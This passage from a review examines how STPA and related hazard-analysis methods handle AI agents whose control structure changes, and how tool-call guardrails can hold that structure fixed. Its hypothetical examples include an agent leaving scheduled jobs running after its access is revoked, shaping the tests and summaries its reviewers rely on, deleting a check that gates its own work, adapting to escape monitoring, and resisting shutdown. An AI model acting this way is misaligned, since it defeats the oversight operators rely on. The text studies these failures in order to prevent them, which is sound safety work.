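Carlucci and colleagues conclude that STPA required little adaptation, and they applied the default version. To find causes, they used Thomas's scheme, which divides the handbook's two types of scenario into four: the controller acts unsafely despite correct feedback, the controller acts unsafely because its feedback is wrong, a correct command fails to reach the process, or a correct command arrives but the process does not respond as expected.

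Asking these questions revealed several ways the system can differ from its diagram. A process the agent started may keep running after someone stops the agent. A stored credential may still give access after an engineer changes the permissions. The infrastructure may move the agent, so that a stop command goes to its old location. All of these can happen in ordinary software without anyone intending them.

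The constraints also require that, if an agent has used permissions it shouldn't have had, the company revoke any credentials derived from them and remove any accounts or services the agent created. In the customer database example, this would cover the scheduled job that kept changing records after P had revoked A's access. An analyst using the standard method can therefore foresee that an agent may leave behind something that acts on its own. This is the best evidence for the view, and it weakens the claim that a fixed diagram prevents an analyst from seeing anything outside it.

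However, Carlucci and colleagues treat the leftover process only as a reason why stopping the agent might fail. They don't list it as a controller or include it in the table of unsafe actions, and they don't ask what else it could change or what would happen if it acted at the wrong moment.

It is also hard to say how much of the result came from STPA. A language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios, which the team verified, and a second copy of the model grouped them into general types. The paper reports about 30 types, though its table lists 35. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they call the results candidates. A language model trained on a lot of text about software might have suggested leftover processes even without a control structure to guide it.

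### Who would notice a change

The company has to know that an agent's access has changed before it can update the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues examined this with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that Fleming developed at MIT for checking a plan before a detailed design exists. They first described how the published documents say a developer should run its agents, then looked for missing controllers, missing feedback and unassigned responsibilities.

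This more detailed model has 15 controllers, compared with three in the STPA diagram. Six of the 15 are people or human teams, four are pieces of infrastructure, and five are AI systems that monitor, filter or review the work of other AI systems. A coding agent in such a company is therefore supervised partly by models that resemble it. The STPA diagram groups all of these models into larger boxes.

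Four control actions have no named controller in the public documents:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access, including as that access expands
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

A senior safety officer can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit is complete, but the documents name nobody with the power to reduce its use afterwards.

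The first gap matters most for an agent that gains new abilities. The documents describe programs that enforce the access policy, but nobody whose job is to keep the policy up to date. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they don't see how much the permissions have changed over a year. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have such people without disclosing it.

Defenders of the standard approach can fairly count this as a success, since a related method helped identify the unfilled role. But a company must fill that role before asking its analysts to revise the diagram whenever the agent's access changes.

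### What a different method added

STPA is less suited to situations in which nobody gives a clearly unsafe command, so Carlucci and colleagues also used Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM describes a system as a set of interdependent activities, then considers what happens when several are done a little carelessly at once, though each stays within its acceptable range.

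For the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues model four everyday activities: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes code, the company integrates the code, and monitors watch the agent. Two further activities supply the computers and the policies. Integration is the critical point because a single decision to accept or reject the code depends on the developer, the agent, the monitors and the policies. The monitors' assessment may arrive after that decision.

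The first of the four patterns they found is that safeguards weaken together. One set of policies governs all four everyday activities, so pressure to work faster or reduce false alarms affects all of them. Exceptions to the permissions accumulate, someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but safeguards meant to catch what the others miss end up missing the same problems.

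In a second pattern, the model is replaced and the new one immediately behaves differently, while the monitors are still based on the old model's behavior. In the third, the agent supplies an explanation with its code, and the human reviewer reads it before or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

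The fourth pattern is slower. The agent writes code, a developer submits it, the company adds it to the codebase, and the agent reads the codebase when it starts its next task. Over several months, the agent also writes more of the tests and documentation. Suppose it habitually treats a missing delivery date as today's date and writes tests that check for this. A reviewer who later compares new code with the tests and the surrounding code will find no discrepancy, because the agent's mistake has become part of the standard by which people judge its work.

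This is influence over a controller, the hardest of the three kinds of structure change to describe in STPA's terms. The arrows in the diagram and the reviewing rules stay the same. Carlucci and colleagues had already listed in their STPA the general hazard that the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria. But the only unsafe action they linked to it was the agent writing code with security vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content. In the FRAM pattern, none of the code needs to be harmful when the agent writes it.

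STPA could have identified some of this. The STPA causes already included reviewers who trust the agent too much because of its past performance, and overseers who grow used to warning signs. A larger diagram would also have covered the change of model. FRAM's distinct contribution is to show how small effects combine across several safeguards or over many tasks. An analyst who considers one unsafe action at a time will probably miss these combinations, because each action looks safe by itself.

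The comparison between the two methods is informal. The same team used both at the same time, and a language model helped suggest the FRAM patterns. The team reports dropping two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

A more serious limit is that nobody observed a company at work. FRAM is for studying what people actually do, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about what companies intend to do. Without operational data, they couldn't confirm that any of the patterns occurs or say which matters most, so they decline to rank the hazards.

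FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to escape monitoring would break this assumption. STPA does not make it, and the team's list of STPA causes includes a source that sends false feedback. The STPA half of the study would therefore be more useful to a company worried about a deceptive agent, and the FRAM half to one worried about gradual complacency.

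### A general list of causes and its exclusions

Carlucci and colleagues analysed one kind of workplace. Barrett and colleagues instead wanted a list of causes that analysts could reuse, so they chose the simplest control loop they could, in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI. They considered the system only while it is in operation.

Their table has just over 20 rows. Each traces a broken safety constraint back through the control action to a property of AI that might explain the problem. In one, people become dependent on an AI system because it is valuable, so nobody takes the necessary action. In another, the AI gives the sensor false information. Other rows concern a human controller who can't keep up with the AI and has to predict what it will do, or an AI that resists shutdown because staying active serves its other goals.

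One of the less obvious rows describes an AI that disobeys a command because it understands the process better than the controller does and recognises that the command would put the system in a dangerous state. STPA allows for this case because a controller's command can itself be unsafe, but an analyst who assumes that disobedience is always the hazard would overlook it.

Analysts can also read the table in the opposite direction, from a property of AI to its effects. Barrett and colleagues think this would suit people who work on regulation. An engineer would more often start with a particular command and use the rows to think of its possible causes.

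They tried the list on an invented intelligence agency that uses an agent to monitor suspects' conversations for bomb threats. Human overseers check samples of the agent's work and adjust it. In one scenario, an overseer adds a new term for the agent to look for, which unexpectedly changes how it judges everything else. The overseer then relies on an outdated idea of what the agent can detect. The example is useful for an agent whose behaviour changes, but this agent still reads the same conversations and raises flags with the same people.

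Barrett and colleagues found the list easy to apply. This is mildly encouraging but not a strong test, since they wrote both the list and the example. They don't compare the list with those based on other methods or claim that it is complete.

The exclusions are more informative about changing control loops. The paper leaves out systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training or architecture, systems with no single controller, controllers that combine a person with an AI, and automated AI controllers. According to the paper, an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process, but the table covers AI only as a controlled process.

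Some of these cases would be hard to fit into the basic control loop. If an agent could change its own training, it would take over part of the role that DeepSTPA gives developers, above the model. A system might also lack a single controller. For example, two departments might each let an agent edit the same customer records, with neither able to stop the other's agent. An analyst could draw both departments, but could not assign anyone responsibility for the combined result.

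Barrett and colleagues treat these as unfinished work and expect analysts to produce similar tables for other kinds of loop. They leave open whether the approach extends to much more capable AI, for which analysts might at most be able to warn designers that a system is uncontrollable.

Barrett and colleagues cite two earlier authors to show that STPA is useful for AI. Mylius applied it to an agent that does research inside an AI company, assuming a threat model with 18 hazards and analysing one of them in detail. The analysis made explicit several causes that an earlier, unstructured treatment of the same scenario had not, though that treatment was never meant to be exhaustive. They also cite Elif Ayvali's 2025 work as a demonstration of STPA during AI development. Mylius describes the subject of that work as the broader AI development process, so it bears less directly on an agent already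 in operation.

These studies make a good case for using STPA on agents now. A company that tests only its model would miss a slow approval procedure or an unmaintained access policy, both of which it could fix this year. However, the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both the Carlucci and Barrett papers, and Mylius helped with both. None of the studies reports a trial inside a company.

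The agent studies also leave the main question open. In each one, the researchers drew a control structure and analysed it, but never gave the agent a new tool or source of information to see which findings still held. This would be fairly easy to try with the coding agent, even on paper. A second team could add one new capability to the diagram, repeat the analysis, and count how many of the 22 unsafe actions needed rewriting and how many new ones appeared.

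## The view that STPA must model changes in the control structure

Engineers worked with systems that reconfigure themselves before AI agents became common. Two groups have extended STPA to such systems, one for self-adaptive software and the other for teams of pilots and automated aircraft. Both keep the four steps of the standard method, but they add the possible changes to the control structure before the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. They do this because an accident can result if the structure changes in the wrong way, at the wrong time or not at all.

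### Drawing the part that makes the changes

A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, with little or no human help. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements. The robot has to find the edge of the pavement, but a city might paint some edges red with little warning. A robot with only one configuration might miss the edge and drive into traffic, while a self-adaptive robot could switch to a configuration that suits the new markings.

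They divide such a system into two parts. The managed system does the work, such as steering the robot. The managing system observes the managed system and its surroundings, and reconfigures it to meet a goal such as two deliveries an hour.

Most earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems examined only the managed system and assumed that the managing system would make its changes correctly. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, object that managing systems are usually complex software and can go wrong too. They build a reference control structure that contains both parts, in seven steps:

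1. Draw the managing system and the managed system as two boxes, with the changes that pass down and the information that comes back.
2. Fill in the processes and controllers of the managed system, with sensors and actuators where they help.
3. Add commands and disturbances from outside.
4. Connect the two boxes with probes and effectors.
5. Divide the managing system into a Monitor, an Analyzer, a Planner and an Executor.
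6. Add a store of knowledge that these components share.
7. Add any higher-order controller that can alter the managing system, for example by changing its goals.

A probe monitors the managed system, as a sensor monitors a process. An effector changes the managed system's configuration, for example by retuning a sensor or switching off an actuator. The drawing can therefore represent some changes in structure, if the designers built an effector to make them.

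Inside the managing system, the Monitor records data from the probes. The Analyzer checks whether the system is meeting its goals and, if it isn't, works out possible new configurations. The Planner chooses one and plans how to reach it, and the Executor applies it. Diemert and Weber treat the shared knowledge store as a process model for all these components, so one outdated entry can cause errors in several of them.

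Once the diagram includes these parts, the analyst can ask STPA's four questions about reconfiguring. Diemert and Weber do this for a water heater whose settings depend on the water flowing in. In one unsafe control action they identify, the Monitor updates the knowledge about the inflow too late. The Analyzer then works from old data, and the managing system may choose settings that overheat the water.

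### Four types of adaptation

After drawing the control structure, the analyst lists the adaptations the system can make and sorts them into types by whether they affect safety and how much engineers can prove about them before the system operates. Diemert and Weber explain the types with the same water heater. Its one hazard is outflowing water that stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

- **Type 0 (non-interference):** the adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function. Suppose an independent monitor measures the outflow and, if it passes 90 °C, closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The managing system can then adjust the heater's settings without creating the hazard.
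- **Type I (static assurance):** the adaptation affects safety, but engineers have defined every option in advance and shown that it is safe wherever the heater is meant to operate. For example, the managing system chooses among ten tested settings.
- **Type II (constrained assurance):** engineers have defined every option, but some are safe only under certain conditions. One aggressive setting suits only fast-flowing water below 2 °C, so the managing system must collect data on the inflow before choosing it.
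- **Type III (dynamic assurance):** engineers cannot list the options or show in advance that they are safe. For example, a neural network controls the heating, and the managing system can change the network's parameters and even its number of layers.

An adaptation's type depends more on the design around it than on the number of options it has. A Type I adaptation can have infinitely many options if engineers can show that the whole range is safe. The neural network would be Type 0 if engineers could show that an independent monitor prevents overheating whatever the network does.

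Each type has its own list of things for the analyst to consider. For Type I, the managing system might apply an option that isn't on the approved list, perhaps because the stored list is corrupt. For Type II, it might apply an approved option under the wrong conditions. Even a Type 0 adaptation can do harm indirectly, for example if a probe makes so many requests that a controller has no processor time left for critical tasks.

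Type III has the longest list because testing has to continue after the system starts operating. Diemert and Weber require engineers to make a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, and to show five things in it beforehand:

- The managing system carries out a change safely.
- The adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence available so far, such as simulations.
- The procedure for testing new options is suitable, even if it has limitations.
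- The managing system will not apply an option that it has found unsafe.
- The managing system detects and responds to changes in a set of safety indicators.

During operation, the managing system adds its test results and the indicator readings to the safety case. In the water heater, it runs each candidate network through a set of simulations before installing it. One indicator is how long the water stays within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If that time exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour, the managing system resets the controller.

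Diemert and Weber don't claim that this makes a Type III adaptation as safe as a Type I adaptation. An automated test can miss problems, so some doubt about the chosen option always remains. The indicators are meant to catch some of the missed problems before they cause harm.

### What the extended method found

Diemert and Weber applied the method to the water heater and to two published examples of self-adaptive systems. One, DeltaIoT, is a network of small wireless sensors that report incidents to security staff. The other, UNDERSEA, is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that takes measurements and adjusts its speed and sensors as conditions change.

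| System | Adaptation type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| UNDERSEA | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one DeltaIoT scenario, interference prevents some sensors from sending data. The network's goals conflict, and the Planner can't find a new configuration that satisfies all of them, so it produces no plan. The network stays as it is, and security staff never hear about an incident. An analyst who considered only the dangers of reconfiguring would miss this case, because the danger comes from the network's failure to reconfigure.

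In an UNDERSEA scenario, the Monitor correctly detects that a sensor has slowed down. But the stored model of how speed affects the sensor's accuracy is wrong, so the Analyzer proposes too high a speed. The vehicle speeds up and records inaccurate measurements.

Diemert and Weber found that they could draw everything in the published descriptions at their chosen level of detail. They also report a number of unsafe control actions comparable to those in other STPA studies. However, nobody analysed the same systems with plain STPA, so the counts don't show that the extension improves on it. Diemert and Weber acknowledge this and suggest a trial in which one group of analysts uses the original method and another uses theirs. They leave run-time hazard analysis to future work.

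The three systems change in limited ways. The water heater gets new control settings, the sensor network transmits differently, and the underwater vehicle adjusts its sensors and speed. No system in the published scenarios gains an actuator that its designers did not give it.

### Teams whose members and roles change

The second extension addresses teamwork between people and machines. With an ordinary autopilot, the pilot sets a goal, supervises and intervenes when necessary. Two human pilots work together more flexibly, passing tasks back and forth, checking each other's understanding and sometimes changing who is in charge. Aircraft designers want pilots and drones to cooperate in similar ways. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, argue that standard STPA needs more guidance to handle such teams systematically.

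They identify nine kinds of interaction. The examples below imagine a pilot who leads several drones in a search for a missing hiker.

| Interaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Two drones agree which way each will turn to avoid a collision |
| Mutually closing control loops | One drone observes the wind that another needs to know about to hold its position |
| Cognitive alignment | The pilot and the drones agree on which areas the team has already searched |
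| Shared authority | The pilot and an operator on the ground can both redirect the same drone |
| Transfer of authority | The pilot hands a drone over to the ground operator |
| Dynamic authority | A drone may choose its own route, but only while it has no radio contact |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The lead pilot turns back and a second pilot takes command |
| Dynamic membership | A drone runs low on power and a fresh one takes its place |
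| Dynamic connectivity | A hill blocks the pilot's signal, so commands reach a drone through its neighbour |

In the last four rows, a single fixed diagram would be wrong for part of the flight. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore use a generic control structure in which the analyst can show that a controller may join, a link may disappear or authority may move. Each controller's process model covers its collaborators as well as the process it controls, because a drone with an accurate model of the terrain can still cause an accident if it incorrectly predicts what another drone will do.

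They also describe seven aspects of a team's structure that affect how its members interact. Two are especially relevant to AI agents: whether the controllers were designed together or first meet in the field, and whether their intentions are cooperative, mixed or adversarial.

Kopeikin and colleagues categorised 101 examples from the aerospace literature to see how common these interactions are. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The researchers caution that the sample doesn't represent all aerospace systems, but it suggests that designers are moving towards teams whose structure changes.

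### Unsafe combinations of control actions

An ordinary unsafe control action concerns one controller and one action, but in a team, two actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, develops a method called STPA-Teaming for finding these combinations. It looks for four kinds of authority problem: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches.

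Suppose two drones can each watch the north side of a valley, the south side, both or neither. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In one, both drones watch only the north, so the team has an overlap in the north and a gap in the south, even though watching the north is a good choice for either drone alone. As in standard STPA, the analyst then adds the context that makes the combination hazardous, such as an injured hiker on the south side.

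Timing adds more cases. For two controllers and two actions, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orders in which one controller starts or stops an action before the other starts or stops a different one. For example, one drone might leave the north side before the other reaches the south, leaving the whole valley unwatched for a while. A transfer of authority can fail similarly if the pilot releases a drone before the ground operator takes control of it.

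A mismatch means the controllers' powers don't fit together. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) describe a related mismatch that arises as machines take over human tasks, in which one agent has the authority to do something while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has the extra task of monitoring the other. They also point out that US airworthiness rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the pilot's tool and so don't anticipate this division of work. The customer database has the same mismatch if the engineer (E) is responsible for the accuracy of records that only the agent (A) changes.

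The number of combinations grows quickly. If each of *n* controllers can take or not take each of *m* actions, there are 2^(*n* × *m*) combinations. Three controllers with four actions each have 4,096, even before the analyst considers timing. In standard STPA, the analyst would ask only 48 questions about the same team, four for each of the 12 pairs of controller and action.

Kopeikin keeps the number of combinations manageable with an algorithm that relies on abstraction and automates part of the search. In the valley example, an analyst could begin by treating the drones as a single team and asking only whether any of them is watching each side, which reduces 16 combinations to four. For the team with three controllers and four actions, the same abstraction reduces 4,096 combinations to 16.

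A model that records only whether any drone is watching can show gaps but not overlaps, because one drone or two could be watching. The analyst has to distinguish between the drones again wherever duplication could be dangerous. Abstraction therefore saves work only to the extent that the analyst can settle some cases without knowing which drone does what.

In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe combination could occur, looking first for causes within the individual controllers, then in the nine interactions, and then elsewhere, such as in a faulty sensor. The two drones might both watch the north because a relay passed the pilot's command to the wrong one, which is a problem of dynamic connectivity. The problem could also be one of dynamic membership, if one of the drones had just replaced another that was covering the south, without learning how the team had divided the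 valley.

### Evidence from aircraft and other uses

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that already had a hazard analysis. His method found causes that the earlier analysis had not. Robertson (2019) had already applied standard STPA to this kind of team in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*.

Kopeikin and colleagues give an example of what standard STPA can find in such a system. A fleet controller proposes plans for a group of drones, and a human operator approves them. The operator may approve a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission. One cause is that the fleet controller revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. STPA found this without the extension, although the cause is an interaction between two controllers.

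The new causes found in Kopeikin's case study are encouraging, but they don't establish how much the extension adds. A second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, especially when the analyst invented the method. A trial like the one Diemert and Weber suggest would be a fairer test.

An earlier MIT extension of STPA had a similar aim. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), Johnson added four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination for analysts to consider. He applied the extended method to the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations and found hazardous scenarios that were not in the official hazard analysis. The official analysis was a functional hazard analysis, however, so some of the additional scenarios may have come from using STPA at all rather than from the extension.

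*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies STPA-Teaming to a design still at the concept stage. Aircraft that communicate by laser must keep their beams pointed at each other while they move, so each depends on what the other does. Bishop found that poor coordination, as well as component failures, could break the link. This shows that someone other than Kopeikin, who invented the method, can use it on a new kind of system. But Leveson supervised all four of these theses, so independent evidence is still lacking.

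### Fitting an agent's changes into the two schemes

Both extensions work well for changes that a company makes to its own agent. In the customer database example, the permission service (P) can act as a managing system that reconfigures A by changing its access. If P chooses from ten access profiles that engineers have tested, the adaptation is Type I. If one of those profiles is safe only while a recent backup exists, the adaptation is Type II. If P composes new permissions for each task, the adaptation is Type III. An analyst who considers these cases will ask what happens if P applies the wrong profile or fails to detect that a backup has failed.

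Changes that A makes to its own situation are harder to classify. The table shows how both schemes classify the scheduled job, the monitor's alerts and the work summaries from the earlier example.

| Structure change | Diemert and Weber | Kopeikin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **New actuator:** A creates a scheduled job that changes records | Type I if engineers have defined the possible jobs and shown them to be safe; otherwise closest to Type III | Dynamic membership, because the job joins as a controller; it also shares authority over the database with A |
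| **New sensor:** A starts reading the monitor's alerts | Type 0 if the alerts cannot affect how A changes records; otherwise usually closest to Type III | Dynamic connectivity |
| **Influence over a controller:** A writes the summaries that E uses to set access rules | No clear type, because the managed system is affecting the managing system | Mutually closing control loops and cognitive alignment |

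STPA-Teaming describes influence better than the adaptation types do. A supplies part of the feedback that E uses to control A, and STPA-Teaming lets the analyst ask how E's understanding might diverge from the facts. In Diemert and Weber's scheme, the managing system adapts the managed system, so an effect in the opposite direction has no natural place. The closest option is the higher-order controller in their seventh step, but that is an odd way to describe an agent writing a summary.

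The schemes also prompt the analyst to ask whether anything could join the team or gain a connection or authority. Standard STPA allows these questions but doesn't include them for every system. An analyst who asked whether A could add members to the team might well think of scheduled jobs.

### Changes that nobody listed

Both methods still need someone to anticipate the kind of change. This is true even of Type III, where engineers don't have to list the options, because Diemert and Weber define an adaptation by the parameters that can change and any constraints on them. In the water heater, engineers can't predict which of countless possible neural networks the managing system will choose. They do know what the network will be connected to, and that it will only control how much the water is heated.

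An agent with general access to a computer has no such list. It could create a scheduled job, store a password for later use or ask another agent to make a change. Engineers would have to realise that each of these was possible before they could describe it as an adaptation. STPA-Teaming has the same difficulty, because an analyst can only combine the controllers and actions in the diagram.

A defender of these methods could suggest that the analyst add a placeholder controller called "any program that A starts" and assume that it can do everything A can do. The analyst wouldn't need to know what the program is for. The placeholder covers the scheduled job that keeps running after A's access ends, and it also lets the analyst find new combinations, such as A and the program changing the same records at once.

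The placeholder is a good idea, and a company could add it to an existing analysis in an afternoon. It works because it represents a whole class of changes by the most they could do. But it assumes that A's program has no access that A lacks. If the program obtained such access, the analysis would underestimate the danger.

### When the agent can change what manages it

Diemert and Weber also expect the part of a system that makes changes to be separate from the part it changes. Their reference structure assigns monitoring, analysis, planning and execution to components of the managing system, and they warn that the method might not apply to systems with a different design. An AI agent may do all four tasks itself. For example, when A notices that a repair recurs every night and creates a job to handle it, A does the monitoring, analysis and planning, then carries out the change to its own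 means of acting.

A company could restore the separation by adding a test program (T) that runs each new job on a copy of the database before the job goes live. These test runs resemble the simulations for the water heater's neural network. Nobody has to list the possible jobs in advance, because T tests each one and records the result.

Now suppose the company also asks A to maintain T's tests, a plausible task for an agent that writes code. A removes a slow test that no job has ever failed. A month later, A creates a job that would have failed that test. The job passes the remaining tests and damages customer records. Every result in the safety case is accurate, but the tests no longer check everything the engineers thought they did.

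An analyst can draw a diagram in which A changes T and T decides which of A's jobs may run. The analyst could also find some unsafe combinations, such as A editing a test while T is using it. But a more detailed diagram doesn't give the engineers an independent test. They have to show that T's procedure is suitable, and whether it stays suitable now depends on A, whose work T is supposed to check.

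The original losses and hazards remain valid, as does any safeguard that A can't affect. But the company can no longer justify letting A create new kinds of job by arguing that T will catch the bad ones.

Diemert and Weber could reasonably reply that they never promised engineers could prove every adaptation safe at design time, and that Type III exists to mark the adaptations that can't be proven safe then. If an agent's possible changes are too numerous or unfamiliar to list, a Type III classification shows the company that a finished analysis isn't enough. On this view, the classification is useful because it keeps the company from claiming more than it knows.

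The reply is right about design-time proof, but Type III requires more than an absence of proof. Diemert and Weber say that an adaptation must meet all the criteria for its type. For Type III, one criterion is that the managing system assesses the options at run time. A scheduled job that nobody tests doesn't meet this criterion and, strictly speaking, has no type. The same problem arises, less visibly, when A can rewrite the tests, because an assessment takes place but A can decide what it covers.

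A company can therefore use the types to decide what to build before giving an agent more freedom. It could let A create jobs only from a set of tested templates, which would make the adaptation Type I. Or it could allow new kinds of job but keep the tests out of A's reach, which would make the adaptation Type III. The first option limits what A can do, and the second requires paying for continual testing. Either way, the company has to show that A cannot create jobs any other way.

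## The view that the control structure must be held fixed by enforcement

If an agent can't act outside the control structure that the analyst drew, the analysis stays valid however unpredictable the agent is. Supporters of this view put a program between the agent and its tools to check each proposed action and refuse any that breaks the rules. The analyst then needs to know only what the program permits, not everything the agent might try.

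*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) connects this idea to STPA. It covers data flows and the order of tool calls, not control structures. But its guarantees hold only for a known set of tools, and only if every call passes through the checks.

### A calendar agent that reveals too much

Their example agent resolves scheduling conflicts whenever someone edits a calendar. It has tools to list events, update an event and send email. Suppose a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting with the user's consent, then mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. This disclosure happens without any attack on the system and with each tool working as designed.

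Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to anticipate such problems. They list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely communication, so another is late news of a change. The analyst then asks which behaviours could cause each loss and decides which losses are worth addressing. For the calendar agent, this produces two requirements:

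- Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it.
- When the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees.

A program can't check these as written, because words like "essential" need judgement. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate them into formal specifications:

- **Information flow:** Event details are private to people outside the event, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must exclude data that is private with respect to its recipient.
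- **Order of actions:** One email to every attendee must directly follow each call to the update tool.

The first specification relies on information-flow control, in which labels follow data and rules limit where labelled data can go. The colleague attends the meeting and may learn its new time, but he must not learn the appointment's title.

This is only part of STPA, because Doshi and colleagues draw no control structure and don't ask the four questions about each tool call. An analyst who did both might consider the case where the agent sends an email after the update has failed. The second specification, read literally, requires that email, because it applies to every call to the update tool, successful or not.

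### Four tiers and three labels

The specifications are enforced in four tiers:

- **Blocklist:** refuse unacceptable flows, such as private data going into an email.
- **Mustlist:** require certain flows, such as the emails after an update.
- **Allowlist:** let safe flows proceed without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- **Confirmation:** ask the user about ambiguous or high-stakes actions, such as including private information.

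People who see too many confirmation requests stop reading them, so Doshi and colleagues want the system to ask only when a decision could lead to a real loss. Developers can adjust the tiers, for example by requiring confirmation for emails to outsiders but not to coworkers.

The checks depend on knowing what each tool does and what kind of data it returns. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing and calling tools. MCP lets developers attach hints about a tool's behaviour, but the hints are optional. Doshi and colleagues would require at least three labels: what the tool can do (read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a confirmation.

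### What the Alloy model checked

Doshi and colleagues tested the scheme on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains tools, messages and execution steps, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. Each hazard is a condition, such as private data having reached an unauthorised tool. The Alloy Analyzer searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that makes the condition true.

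Without rules, the search quickly found sequences that leaked private data in an external email, but it found none once the rules and confirmations were in place. Safe sequences remained, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants, so the rules hadn't achieved safety by blocking everything the agent did.

The result covers only the tools in the model and sequences within the length limit, so adding a fourth tool would require a new check. In the model, the user's confirmation is also enough to make a flow acceptable, so a user who approved a leak without reading the message would violate no specification.

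When the paper appeared in January 2026, no agent had run under these rules, and the program that would intercept real tool calls was still only planned.

### What researchers have built since

*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, by Hong, She and colleagues, is a follow-up with working checks that involved three of the same researchers. They examined the rules for an airline service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they generated one, partly with automated STPA. This analysis proposed 5,138 candidate requirements, many of them redundant, and they sampled 4% of these.

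They judged that fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements across the three policies. For the medical assistant, they implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The table shows their results with GPT-5 as the agent's model.

| Agent | Enforceable requirements | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
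| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

There were no violations with the checks in place, but this follows from the design, because the same checks define a violation and block it. The success rates are more informative. The airline difference is not statistically significant, but the other two are. Hong, She and colleagues suggest that an agent often recovers after a refusal because the error message explains what was wrong.

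Most of the checks are simple. For example, the tool checks that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Only five of the 93 requirements needed rules about information flow or the order of actions, the two kinds of rule in the calendar example. Most of the checks are built into the tools, not into a separate program that intercepts calls. Those that require changes to the agent, such as asking the user to confirm, are built into the agent's own software, which follows metadata supplied through MCP.

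*Sapien* (2026) describes a system closer to the planned engine. It checks each proposed call against a policy that takes earlier calls into account. However, it generates a policy for each user request, whereas Doshi and colleagues want developers to derive the rules from a hazard analysis. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In tests with five Qwen models, unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents executed none. Task success did not change significantly when the agents received feedback on refusals.

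### The cost of tracking information

Information-flow control can reduce task completion more than simple checks do. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that earlier defences of this kind reduced it by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to malicious instructions hidden in data. They consider the comparison between protected and unprotected agents unfair because it allows the unprotected agent unlimited human approvals and the protected agent none.

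They therefore count how often a person would have to approve an action. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design. It can also ask the user to endorse data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can mark it as trusted once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but a careless endorsement permits all ten actions.

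Enforcement limits what the agent can do partly because of label creep, in which a sensitivity label spreads to everything that uses the labelled data. Once the calendar agent has read about the medical appointment, a cautious system treats all its later emails as private and blocks them. Doshi and colleagues mention a policy that blocks every email after the agent lists events. If an email must also follow each update, this policy would prevent the agent from rescheduling anything after reading the calendar.

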